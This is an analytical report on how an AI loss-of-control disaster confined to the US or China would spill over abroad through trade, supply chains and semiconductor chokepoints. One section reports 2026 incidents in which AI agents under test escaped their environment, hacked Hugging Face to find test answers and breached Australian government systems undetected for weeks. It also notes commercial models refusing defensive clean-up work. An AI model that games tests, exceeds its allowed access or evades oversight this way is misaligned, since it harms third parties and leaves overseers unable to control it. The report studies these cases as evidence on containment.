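# Economic and geopolitical spillover from an AI disaster confined to one country

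## What would an AI disaster confined to one country look like?

This report considers a hypothetical disaster in which people lose control of AI systems in the United States or China, and the direct damage stays mostly inside that country. Other countries could still be harmed. Factories abroad could run short of parts, exporters could lose customers, and banks could have to write down loans to borrowers who can no longer pay. Economists call such effects spillovers.

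The United States and China lead the world in AI and are rivals, so an official in either country could regard an AI disaster in the other as the other's problem, perhaps even as an opportunity. Whether that view is sound depends on how much of the loss would spread abroad and who would bear it. There is no such disaster to study, so the evidence has to come from other shocks, economic models and the much smaller AI incidents of 2026.

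### Loss of control and its degrees

Loss of control means that people can no longer adequately direct, limit or stop an AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), which Somani, Friedman and colleagues wrote for the research organisation RAND, defines it similarly, as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results.

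Other definitions of loss of control differ, mostly over whether people can regain it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected a number of them. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. By that standard, a country that managed to shut down its AI systems after a six-week fight might never have lost control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves open whether control can be regained. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader. Read literally, it covers any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended, which might include a malfunctioning AI office assistant.

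Stix and colleagues get around this by splitting loss of control into degrees. They took 12 concrete scenarios from the literature and placed them on two scales: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. From these they drew three categories:

- A **deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. It stays below the economic threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies use to mark out a national-level event.
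- A **bounded loss of control** does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- A **strict loss of control** is as severe as an event can be, and permanent. Human extinction is the example.

Only a bounded loss of control fits the subject, because it is large enough to matter abroad and it ends, after which other countries can count their losses and decide what to do. A deviation is too small, since something that is not a national event at home will not show up in the trade figures of Germany or Japan. A strict loss of control leaves no unharmed countries for the effects to spill into.

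Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the degrees are loose. Their two scales run from 0 to 100 in arbitrary units, with economic impact as a proxy for both. More important here, neither scale measures geographic spread. A bounded loss of control could strike forty countries at once, so limiting it to one country is a separate and more doubtful assumption.

### Direct harm and spillover

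Suppose an AI system that has escaped control in the United States gets into the computers of a Canadian hospital group and disables them. This is direct cross-border harm, because the system itself did damage abroad. Now suppose a car plant in Mexico stops because its parts supplier in Ohio has had no electricity for three weeks. No AI system tampered with the Mexican plant, so its loss is spillover, which covers any harm abroad that results from the damage in the country of origin or from people's reactions to it.

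Some cases are borderline. If the US government orders data centres to shut down and a Canadian hospital loses the patient records it kept there, the hospital suffers as much as it would from a break-in. The loss still counts as spillover because a government's decision caused it, and such emergency shutdowns are one of the main ways a confined disaster could affect other countries.

People who design incident-reporting rules have arrived at a similar split. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, and they tried these out on ten real and structured incidents. One criterion asks whether containing the incident takes coordination between countries. A separate one asks whether permanent damage in one jurisdiction has downstream effects on others. The second is roughly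 spillover, but the word "permanent" makes it too narrow for the present purpose. The supplier in Ohio gets its electricity back, and nothing there is beyond repair, yet the Mexican plant has still lost three weeks of production. (The framework would flag the disaster anyway by another route, since a developer's loss of control triggers escalation before anyone has confirmed harm.)

### Two reference cases

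This report uses two hypothetical cases as a common basis for comparing channels of spillover. One starts in the United States and the other in China. In each, AI systems disable electric power, payments and logistics for several weeks. Shops cannot take cards, warehouses cannot dispatch trucks, and even factories with stock on hand cannot run their machines. The government then shuts down large parts of the country's computing and networks, which restores control but adds to the damage. National output over the following year is 10 percent lower than it would have been without the disaster.

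The 10 percent figure is an assumption, not a model's estimate, and the loss from a real AI disaster could be far lower or higher. If an entire economy stopped for three weeks and then recovered at once, it would lose a little under 6 percent of a year's output. To reach 10 percent, the disaster must have lasting effects, such as damaged equipment, bankrupt firms, or computing that stays off because nobody trusts it. For example, output could fall by 60 percent for three weeks and stay 7 percent below normal for the remaining 49. This is a severe case, and most of the loss comes after the first three weeks.

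Both cases use the same percentage so that any difference in what other countries lose comes from each economy's place in the world rather than from the size of the shock. A round number also makes the results easy to rescale. Anyone who thinks 5 percent is more likely can halve the losses abroad as a first approximation, though this would be a rough guess for bank panics and shortages of critical parts, whose effects do not scale in proportion.

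### Would the damage stay in one country?

The obvious objection is that software spreads across borders. The best-known precedent is NotPetya, malware that encrypted the data on infected machines and left it useless. According to a White House statement, the Russian military launched it in June 2017 as part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine. According to CFR (2018), an American think tank, it reached about 200,000 computers around the world through a flaw in Microsoft software. That flaw had become public through a leak of tools from the US National Security Agency.

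The victims included the advertising group WPP, the food company Mondelez, the drugmaker Merck and the delivery company FedEx (CNN, 2018). The worst known case is the Danish shipping company Maersk, whose fleet represented nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, according to a case study from Columbia University's school of international affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2022). Maersk lost about $300 million, and ports closed in several parts of the world. The White House described the total cost only as "billions of dollars" across Europe, Asia and the Americas.

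Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the cybersecurity firm ESET that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine. If that is a share of financial losses, Maersk's $300 million loss must fit within the other 20 percent. The total would then be at least $1.5 billion and Ukraine's part at least $1.2 billion, before counting losses at Merck or FedEx. That is possible, but the 80 percent may instead describe infections, which a security firm can measure more easily than financial losses. Either way, most of the harm seems to have fallen on the intended target, and the rest was still enough to close ports on other continents.

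The infection of Maersk's computers was direct cross-border harm, while a retailer with clean computers whose goods sat in a Maersk container suffered spillover. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the disruption spread from the firms NotPetya hit directly to their customers, amplifying the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. The same mechanism would apply in a national disaster, and a lack of substitutes would again make the losses worse. The fourfold figure can't be carried over, because it measures profits rather than output and many of the firms hit directly were multinationals with customers everywhere.

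NotPetya is also a poor guide to the size of such a disaster. A tenth of a year's American output is about $3 trillion, hundreds of times any natural reading of "billions". Ukraine is also a small part of the world economy, so even a perfectly contained NotPetya would have been little guide to the effects of a disaster in a great power. The case is useful mainly for showing how containment fails. The malware spread to Danish offices simply because they ran the same software, with the same flaw, as Ukrainian ones. *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, describes the spread beyond the original target as inadvertent.

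The incidents of 2026 involved AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own over many steps. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its models in an environment that it had meant to keep off the open internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) found no sign of any wider purpose. The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The models also got into four accounts on four other services.

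The harm was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models that its users download. If the agents had altered those models, users who downloaded them could have spread the damage to other countries by bringing it into their own systems.

Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion through its own AI-assisted monitoring and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue later said the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated. OpenAI named itself five days after the announcement. Accounts differ on how it found out. OpenAI says its own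 security team spotted the anomalous activity. Forlini, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI realised it had lost control of the agent only after Hugging Face's announcement, with employees beginning to see the signs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. Both accounts can be true.

After an American laboratory's agents caused the attack, Hugging Face first tried to analyse it with commercial models from Anthropic. These refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then turned to an openly available model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines, to help with the clean-up.

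After this, OpenAI went back through its records and found that Hugging Face had not been the first. On 19 June an internal agent with a question about medical spending had tried to get non-public data from one Australian government institute, failed, and moved on to the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. There it succeeded. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

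| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the Medicare statistics portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the weakness exists |

The news did not reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator until nine days after the email. According to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026), the agent had also reached the systems of a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria. Another case, involving unpublished fire statistics in New South Wales, came out in October. The state government believes it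 also happened in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

The breach did little harm to people in Australia. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened any patient's records. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" but the breach itself utterly unacceptable. The political reaction was out of proportion to the data taken. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

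All of these incidents were deviations on Apollo's scale, meaning they did little harm and were easy enough to stop once someone noticed. They can't show what a bounded loss of control would do, but they do show how easily one could cross a border. The Medicare agent didn't need to copy itself to Australia or plan to leave the United States. It reached an Australian server because the information it was looking for was there. There is no record of anyone knowing about this for 54 days. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources before people detect them, and 54 days is a long time for a system to do that. OpenAI has since cut these research environments off from the live internet, and it says in a blog post quoted by Smalley and Greig that its current monitoring would have caught the Australian activity.

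An AI disaster confined to one country is more plausible for some causes than for others. Stix and colleagues argue that the danger from an AI system depends heavily on where its operators have installed it and what they allow it to do, and they count plain malfunctions, as well as misaligned goals, among the possible triggers. If the AI systems that ran one country's power grid and cleared its domestic payments failed, the damage would be national because the systems were only permitted to operate there. A system that pursued its own goal and would benefit from more computing power would be harder to confine, since it could use a server in Frankfurt as well as one in Virginia. Keeping that kind of failure within one country would take either very quick containment or a good deal of luck.

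Confinement therefore requires that no copies of the AI system run abroad and that no shared software carries the damage out, as Microsoft's did in 2017. The Australian breach shows that the system must also not reach foreign machines from home. Nothing in the record suggests that these conditions would hold by default, but the two reference cases assume them to isolate spillover. If AI systems were also wrecking hospitals and power stations abroad, other countries' stake in the disaster would be obvious without tracing trade links. The assumption also makes the estimates of foreign losses low for a disaster of the same size at home, because they leave out any direct harm abroad.

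## How does a collapse of output in one great power reach other economies through trade?

A country whose output collapses stops delivering goods to others and stops buying from them. Both reference cases would do both kinds of damage at once. How much a trading partner suffers depends on whether it can replace the missing parts and on how large a share of its output the collapsed country used to buy.

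### Missing parts and missing customers

In the Chinese case, suppose a Polish factory builds washing machines around Chinese motors, and the motor plant shuts down because it loses power. For several weeks nothing changes in Poland, because ships that sailed before the disaster are still arriving. Then deliveries stop. Once the factory has used up its stock, its managers can buy motors elsewhere, redesign the machine around a different motor, or halt the line. If they halt it, shops run short of washing machines, and the factory cancels its orders for door seals. The Slovak firm that makes the seals loses sales even though it has never bought anything from China.

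A container ship takes a month or more to get from China to northern Europe, so the Chinese plant could be running again before anyone in Poland feels the shortage. A three-week stoppage would leave a three-week gap in deliveries, which a factory with enough motors in its warehouse could get through. The months of reduced Chinese output that follow would be harder to withstand.

In the American case, lost orders matter more. American shops can't take payments, importers cancel shipments, and a furniture factory in Vietnam sends its workers home. Those workers spend less, so Vietnamese shops lose sales too.

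The United States imports roughly $4 trillion of goods and services a year, equal to about 5 percent of the rest of the world's output. If US imports fell by 10 percent, in line with US output, the direct loss to other countries would be about 0.5 percent of their output, before any knock-on effects. Imports usually fall further than output in a slump, because people put off buying cars and machinery, which countries trade heavily. In 2009 the volume of world trade fell by about 12 percent, several times as much as world output. If US imports fell by 20 or 30 percent, the direct loss to other countries would be between 1 and 1.5 percent of their output.

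That is an average, and the loss would vary widely between countries. If sales to American buyers fell by a tenth, a country that sells them a quarter of its output would lose 2.5 percent of its output, while one that sells them 2 percent would lose 0.2 percent.

China is more important as a supplier than as a customer. Its surplus in goods trade reached a record $1.2 trillion in 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2026). The United States runs a large deficit, so compared with a collapse there, a collapse in China would do more of its damage by cutting off supplies and less by reducing demand for other countries' exports.

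### How a cheap part can stop expensive production

The value of a country's exports is a poor guide to the harm from losing them. Suppose three firms together make 1,000 cars a day. One makes a sensor and sells it for $5. Another builds the sensor into a brake controller that sells for $200. The third does all the remaining work and sells the finished car for $30,000. The cars made each day are worth $30 million, and the sensors account for $5,000 of that, or about 0.017%.

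Suppose the sensor maker, which is in the country of origin, shuts down. Nobody can sell a car without working brakes, so if no other sensor is available, the whole $30 million a day is lost.

The firms' total loss depends on how soon they find a replacement. Say the controller firm has five days of sensors in stock and needs 15 days to find and approve another supplier, which charges $15. The car plant then stands idle for ten days and loses $300 million of output, though overtime may recover some of it later. After that, the more expensive sensor adds $10 to the cost of each car, or $10,000 a day. At that rate, the added cost would take 3,000 days to equal the output lost in one idle day. If the controller firm had held 15 days of stock, the plant would not have stopped.

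Economists' standard shortcut for estimating such losses, based on a 1978 theorem by Charles Hulten, multiplies the percentage fall in a producer's output by that producer's sales as a share of total output. By this rule, losing the sensor maker would reduce total output by a sixtieth of one percent, when in fact all output is lost. The rule is accurate for small changes in a well-functioning economy, but it fails here because the change is large and the sensor has no substitute.

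*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) analyzes the effects of large shocks. The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far buyers shift between inputs when relative prices change by one percent. At zero, production uses inputs in fixed proportions, as with the sensor. At one, buyers shift so that each input's share of spending stays constant, and Hulten's rule holds even for large shocks. Between zero and one, an input's share of spending grows as it becomes scarcer, and each further unit lost reduces output by more than the one before.

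Oil in the 1970s is their best-known application. Oil supply fell by about 13 percent, and oil's share of world output rose from about 1.8 to 7.6 percent as the price went up. The two calculations are:

- **Hulten's rule:** 1.8 percent × 13 percent = a loss of about 0.23 percent of world output.
- **Allowing for the rising share:** the average of 1.8 and 7.6 percent is 4.7 percent, and 4.7 percent × 13 percent = a loss of about 0.61 percent.

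So the lack of substitutes almost triples the estimated loss. It may also help explain why sharp rises in the oil price have come before almost every US recession, although the oil industry looks too small to cause one. The economics blog Marginal Revolution describes this old puzzle in *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017).

In a national collapse, thousands of suppliers would stop producing in the same week. A buyer who lost a supplier in Ohio couldn't switch to one in Michigan, and producers in other countries would have more new customers than they could serve. Computer chips are the most obvious example, but buyers would also struggle to replace any other part that takes months to approve.

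### What happened to firms after real disasters

The theory leaves open how quickly real firms find substitutes. Natural disasters help answer this because they hit some firms and not others for reasons unrelated to business.

Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) studied the earthquake that struck north-eastern Japan in March 2011, along with the tsunami and the nuclear accident at Fukushima. They used records from a credit-reporting agency covering about half of all Japanese firms, including nearly every firm with more than five employees. The records list each firm's suppliers and customers, so the researchers could map who traded with whom and mark the firms in the disaster area. They then compared the sales growth of firms near the disaster in the supply chain with that of firms further away, over the following year:

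| Firm's link to the disaster area | Fall in sales growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Bought from a firm there | 3.8 |
| Sold to a firm there | 3.1 |
| Bought from a customer of a firm there | 2.8 |
| Sold to a supplier of a firm there | 2.1 |

Losing a supplier hurt firms somewhat more than losing a customer. The damage faded slowly along the supply chain, and firms two steps away from the company first hit still lost most of what its direct partners lost.

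Japan's four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6 percent of the country's output, so the 2.2-percentage-point fall in their growth would by itself have taken about 0.1 points off national growth. Using a model fitted to the firm data, Carvalho and colleagues put the full loss at 0.47 points, in a country that had been growing by 0.6 percent a year. When they cut the links between the disaster area and the rest of Japan in the model, the loss fell to 0.21 points, which means supply chains more than doubled it.

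The economic damage from a disaster also depends on where it strikes. The same model suggests that a major earthquake in Tokai, a manufacturing hub in central Japan, could reduce growth by as much as 2.17 percentage points in a bad but conceivable case. The researchers attribute this to Tokai's central place in Japan's supply chains. China and the United States hold similar places in global supply chains.

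The same earthquake also reduced output abroad. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, studied the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies, which relied heavily on parts from Japan. Their output in the United States fell roughly one for one with their imports, so a plant that received 20 percent fewer parts made about 20 percent less, as it would if production followed a fixed recipe. The published version (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2019) concludes that firms find it harder to replace inputs than earlier estimates had suggested.

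Subsidiaries are an extreme case, since they often use parts that their parent company designed and makes. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, studied ordinary commercial relationships between large American companies and their suppliers by matching suppliers' locations to decades of hurricanes, floods and other disasters. When a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, and the losses were larger when the supplier made something specialised. The damage also reached the customer's other suppliers, as with the Slovak firm and its door seals. Carvalho and colleagues note that it spread to other suppliers only when the supplier hit by the disaster made specialised inputs that were hard to replace.

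China's lockdown in early 2020 is closer to the reference cases, because a government stopped production in a great power while most of the world was still working. *Supply Shocks in Supply Chains* (Lafrogne-Joussier, Martin and Mejean, 2022) compares French firms that had been importing from China just before the lockdown with similar firms that had not. Between February and June, the importers' domestic sales fell by 5.5 percent and their exports by 5 percent relative to the other firms. Importers with large inventories coped better, but surprisingly, those that had followed the usual advice to buy from several countries did not. One possible reason is that other supplier countries, such as Italy, locked down a few weeks later.

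These comparisons measure how much worse exposed firms did than other firms, but a disaster may have affected the other firms too. The method misses any loss common to the whole country, and it exaggerates the national loss if unexposed firms pick up orders that exposed firms couldn't fill. Most of the disasters were also small compared with the economies around them, so buyers had plenty of undamaged suppliers. In that respect, the comparisons probably understate the effect of a national collapse.

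*Global Supply Chains in the Pandemic* (Bonadio, Huo and colleagues, 2021) avoids the benchmark problem by modelling 64 economies together. It simulates the 2020 lockdowns as a loss of labour in each country and finds that output fell by an average of about 30 percent while the lockdowns lasted. About a quarter of that fall came through foreign supply chains, and the rest came from each country's own lockdown. Because every country shut down at once, the quarter isn't a spillover rate, but it suggests that even in a shock this large, the foreign part was smaller than the domestic part in a typical economy. A country with no disaster of its own would face only the foreign part.

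### Published spillover rates

Economists at international institutions have tried to measure spillovers directly, using decades of data on how countries' growth moves together. The spillover rate is the percentage of output that other countries lose for each one percent lost by the country where the downturn began.

*The Global Role of the U.S. Economy*, a World Bank study by Kose, Lakatos and colleagues (2017), gives some of the highest estimates of spillover from the United States. A one-point rise in US growth is associated with a rise of 0.8 points in other advanced economies and 0.6 points in emerging and developing ones after a year. If falls spill over at the same rates, the American reference case, a 10 percent fall in US output, would reduce output by 8 percent in other advanced economies and 6 percent in emerging and developing ones. The loss in the advanced economies would be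 deeper than in 2009 or 2020.

The figures for China are much lower. *China's Slowdown and Global Financial Market Volatility*, an IMF working paper by Cashin, Mohaddes and Raissi (2016), estimated that a one percent fall in Chinese output lowers world growth by 0.23 percentage points in the short run. China was then about a sixth of the world economy, so its own fall accounts for about 0.17 of those points. That leaves about 0.06 points for everyone else, or a spillover rate a little below 0.1. China's share of world trade is larger now than in the data behind this estimate, so the rate today is probably higher.

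In *Global Spillovers of a China Hard Landing* (2019), Ahmed, Correa and colleagues at the US Federal Reserve examined a much worse case, a financial crisis in China with a sharp drop in growth. Using three methods, they concluded that other emerging economies would suffer most, especially exporters of oil, metals and other commodities that China buys. The United States would suffer mainly because investors everywhere would become more cautious, and much less because of lost trade.

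This helps to explain why the American and Chinese rates are so far apart. The direct loss of sales to the United States equals 0.05 percent of foreign output for each one percent fall in US output, or up to 0.15 percent if imports fall much faster than output. The World Bank rates are at least four times the upper figure. Knock-on effects and shortages of parts account for some of the gap. The rest must come from financial markets and confidence, or from events such as oil shocks and pandemics that hit the United States and its partners together. Statistical methods struggle to separate the effects of such events from true spillovers.

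For trade alone, a spillover rate of 0.1 to 0.3 seems a reasonable working range in the American case. This takes the direct loss of customers, roughly doubles it to account for knock-on spending cuts, and adds a small allowance for missing parts. The same range seems reasonable for China, where lost customers matter less and missing parts matter more. At these rates, either reference case would cost the average foreign economy 1 to 3 percent of a year's output through trade. The range is a judgement, not a model estimate, and its upper end could easily be too low if critical parts ran out.

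### Why a 10 percent collapse might not follow these rates

Nobody has data on a 10 percent collapse in a modern great power's output. The worst year for US output since 1950 was 2009, when it fell by roughly 2.5 percent, leaving it about 5 percent below where normal growth would have put it. Applying the published rates to the reference cases therefore means extrapolating well beyond the data behind them.

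These estimates could be far too low. Firms can cover a small shortage with the parts in their warehouses, so it barely shows in output statistics. In a large shortage, those stocks run out and production stops all at once, as in the example of the car. Similarly, a rival supplier that can raise output by 5 percent can fill a small gap but is almost useless for a big one. Buyers then bid against each other for what remains, and firms in poor countries are outbid. Some exporters would go bankrupt before their American customers came back.

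The rates could also be too high for reasons besides the common shocks they include. Governments that do little about a mild slowdown would respond to a collapse with public spending, cheap credit and emergency stocks. Some foreign firms would gain, since a Vietnamese factory can sell to customers whose Chinese supplier has closed. A great power in a slump also buys less oil and copper, so their prices fall, which hurts Saudi Arabia and Chile but helps India and Japan.

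Splitting the disaster into stages makes it easier to see which effect would be larger. In the example given earlier, output falls by 60 percent for three weeks and then stays 7 percent low for 49. About a third of the year's loss occurs in the first three weeks, and no published rate is useful for a stoppage that deep. The other two thirds occurs in the later stage, which resembles a very bad recession. The rates are more believable there, provided that the missing 7 percent doesn't include many parts that foreign firms can't get elsewhere.

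### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The world economy suffered a severe shock of this kind in 2026. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February, and the fighting closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which the Gulf states ship most of their oil. By April, Gulf producers were pumping 14.4 million barrels a day less than before the war. World supply was down by 12.8 million barrels a day, or about 12 percent, according to the International Energy Agency's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for May. During those weeks, the shortfall was almost as large, as a share of world supply, as the one in Baqaee and Farhi's calculation for the 1970s.

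The supply of a critical input had collapsed in one region, and buyers had to cope. They did so in several ways at once:

- Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent some of their exports to terminals outside the strait.
- Exporters around the Atlantic, such as the United States and Brazil, shipped 3.5 million more barrels a day than in February.
- Governments and companies drew about 4 million barrels a day from stocks in March and April.
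- Refiners processed less crude, and China cut its seaborne imports by 3.6 million barrels a day between February and April.

Oil demand was also lower than a year earlier, by 5 million barrels a day in the second quarter and 3.8 million in the third, according to IEA figures reported in Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026).

In April the IMF published forecasts for different lengths of war, so readers can check its expectations against events. The October row comes from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) and Lawder's *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026).

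| Forecast for 2026 | Average oil price (per barrel) | World growth |
|---|---|---|
| April, if there had been no war | not given | 3.4% |
| April, short war | $82 | 3.1% |
| April, adverse scenario | about $100 | 2.5% |
| April, severe scenario | about $110 | about 2% |
| October | $96 | 3.1% |

The war lasted longer than the short-war forecast had assumed. The August edition of the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) describes how a ceasefire in mid-June broke down and the strait was effectively closed again in early July. The oil price ended up close to the adverse scenario, yet by October the IMF expected the same growth it had forecast for a short war, 0.6 percentage points higher than in the adverse scenario.

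Part of the explanation is that the oil shortage, though severe, was small compared with the world economy. From March to September, world supply averaged 8 million barrels a day, or about 7.5 percent, less than the year before. Oil made up a little over 2 percent of world output before the war and perhaps 3 percent at the higher prices. Baqaee and Farhi's method gives a loss of about 0.2 percent of world output while the shortage lasted, close to the loss the IMF expected from a short war. Oil's share of the world economy stayed far below the 7.6 percent used in the 1970s calculation, largely because oil stocks covered so much of the shortfall.

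The other part was luck, in the form of heavy investment in AI. The IMF credits this investment with lifting growth in the countries building data centres and in those supplying the equipment, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. Without it, growth would have been lower, though the forecasts don't show by how much.

The countries closest to the war also lost the most, which the average does not show. In January the IMF forecast that the Middle East and Central Asia would grow by 3.9 percent. In April it expected Iran's economy to shrink by 6.1 percent. By October it expected the whole region to shrink by 0.3 percent and Saudi Arabia by 3.3 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026). The region makes up roughly 7 or 8 percent of the world economy, so its downgrade alone would lower world growth by about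 0.3 points. The forecast for the whole world fell by only 0.2 points between January and October. The rest of the world as a whole therefore did about as well as the IMF had expected before the war, with gains from AI offsetting losses from oil.

Countries outside the region fared very differently, and energy importers with no part in the AI boom did worst. In April the IMF cut its 2026 growth forecast by 1.5 points for the Philippines and 0.5 points for Britain, but by only 0.1 points for the United States, which exports more energy than it imports. (The Philippine figure also reflects a fall in public investment.) In October, emerging and developing economies as a group were heading for 3.7 percent growth, down from 4.5 percent in 2025, while advanced economies were speeding up slightly, from 2.0 to 2.1 percent. Associated Press' *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth,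 IMF warns* (2026) reports that 32 countries accounted for 95 percent of global growth, down from 54 in April.

The recovery was uneven too. By October, Gulf oil exports were 26 percent below their pre-war level, but exports of refined products and liquefied petroleum gas were still down by about half. European diesel cost 77 percent more than before the war (Schuler, *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles*, 2026). Brazilian crude can replace much of Kuwait's, but a lost refinery takes years to replace. On 2 December crude still cost about $96 a barrel. Mines had struck five tankers in two days, but oil kept flowing (Ship & Bunker, *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact*, 2026). The IMF's October forecast may still be too optimistic, since it assumed that oil and gas shipments through the strait would resume by March.

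The closure is good evidence that the world can lose a tenth of a vital input for months without a global recession. It is weaker evidence about the collapse of a great power's output, because oil is one of the easiest vital inputs to replace. Many countries produce it, one barrel is much like another, and governments had stored it for such emergencies. By the end of July the world had used up 410 million barrels of its stocks, and the IEA warned that they were running down fast. No government keeps a reserve of Chinese motors, or of the thousands of other specialised parts that would stop arriving. The Gulf states also buy much less from the rest of the world than the United States or China does, so the war provides much less evidence about the effects of losing a major customer.

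An AI disaster would probably also end the AI boom that cushioned the oil shock. The Associated Press reports that the United States and China account for more than three quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment, and the IMF's chief economist told AFP that AI had produced almost half of the growth in world trade from 2023 to 2025. If either country shut down large parts of its computing after losing control of AI systems, orders for new equipment would be among the first things it cut. South Korea and Taiwan, which fared better than most economies in 2026, would then be among the most exposed.

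## Which parts of semiconductor supply would fail?

South Korea and Taiwan would lose orders if AI construction halted, but a disaster could also disrupt the chip industry in other ways. A single advanced chip depends on American software, Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and Taiwanese factories. Some of these are chokepoints, stages of production so concentrated in one place or firm that buyers can't quickly replace them. If one were lost, how soon production stopped elsewhere would depend mostly on how much stock its customers held.

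### How an advanced chip is made

Nvidia's engineers in California design its AI processors with software that arranges billions of transistors and checks that they will work together. Nvidia has no chip factory, so it sends the design to TSMC in Taiwan, the largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC coats a polished silicon disc, called a wafer, with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the coating with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. Other equipment etches the pattern into the wafer and adds thin films of metal and insulator. The plant repeats these steps for dozens of layers, which takes several months.

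The processor also needs memory. DRAM is the fast working memory in phones, computers and servers, while flash memory keeps data when the power is off. For AI processors, manufacturers stack DRAM chips into blocks called high-bandwidth memory. TSMC or a contractor then mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a shared base. This step, called advanced packaging, has been a bottleneck since 2023.

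The table shows which countries' companies hold each stage. The figures come from the book *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), except those for DRAM, which are Counterpoint Research estimates in ifeng's *Global DRAM revenue soars 369%* (2026).

| Stage | What the share measures | Shares by company headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Revenue of the ten largest firms without factories, 2025 | US 92%, Taiwan 7%, China 1% |
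| Design software | World market, 2022 | Three US-based firms, one of them German-owned: about 70% |
| Equipment | Revenue of the ten largest suppliers, third quarter of 2025 | US 44%, Netherlands 28%, Japan 24%, China 4% |
| High-end photoresist | World market | Four Japanese firms: about 75% |
| Foundries | World revenue, first quarter of 2026 | Taiwan 78%, China 8%, South Korea 7%, US 3% |
| DRAM | World revenue, third quarter of 2026 | South Korea 67%, US 21%, China 9% |
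| Packaging by contractors | Revenue of the ten largest firms, 2024 | Taiwan 54%, China 29%, US 15%, South Korea 2% |

A chip company's factories may not be in the country where it has its headquarters. Amkor, the American packaging firm in the last row, does most of its work in Asia. Counted by factory location, China had 24 percent of the world's wafer fabrication capacity in 2022, ahead of Taiwan with 18 percent and the United States with 10 percent, according to Boston Consulting Group estimates reproduced in *Taiwan at the Core*. China also had 30 percent of packaging and testing. AEI's *How does semiconductor trade work* points out that chips made in China are generally worth less than average, while those made in Taiwan and South Korea are worth more.

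Most of the world's leading-edge fabrication is in Taiwan, so neither reference case would destroy it directly. Taiwanese plants would stop only if they ran out of inputs, lost their orders, or were caught in a war that followed the disaster.

### If the disaster is in the United States

Chip plants in the United States would stop on the first day, because they need steady power. Restarting them takes far longer than restoring the electricity. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas cut power to Samsung's Austin plant for a few days. The plant needed more than a month to return to normal, because staff had to scrap half-finished wafers and recalibrate the machines. After several weeks without power, as in the reference case, American plants could easily lose three months of production.

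This tenth of world capacity matters because it includes much of Intel's production of PC processors and most of the capacity of Texas Instruments, the largest maker of analog chips. Analog chips handle signals such as voltage and temperature and go into almost every kind of machine.

Design offices would close just as quickly, though chip buyers would notice much later. TSMC already has the designs for the chips it is making now, and could keep making them as long as customers paid. A new processor takes two or three years to develop, so losing a few months of design work would delay future products.

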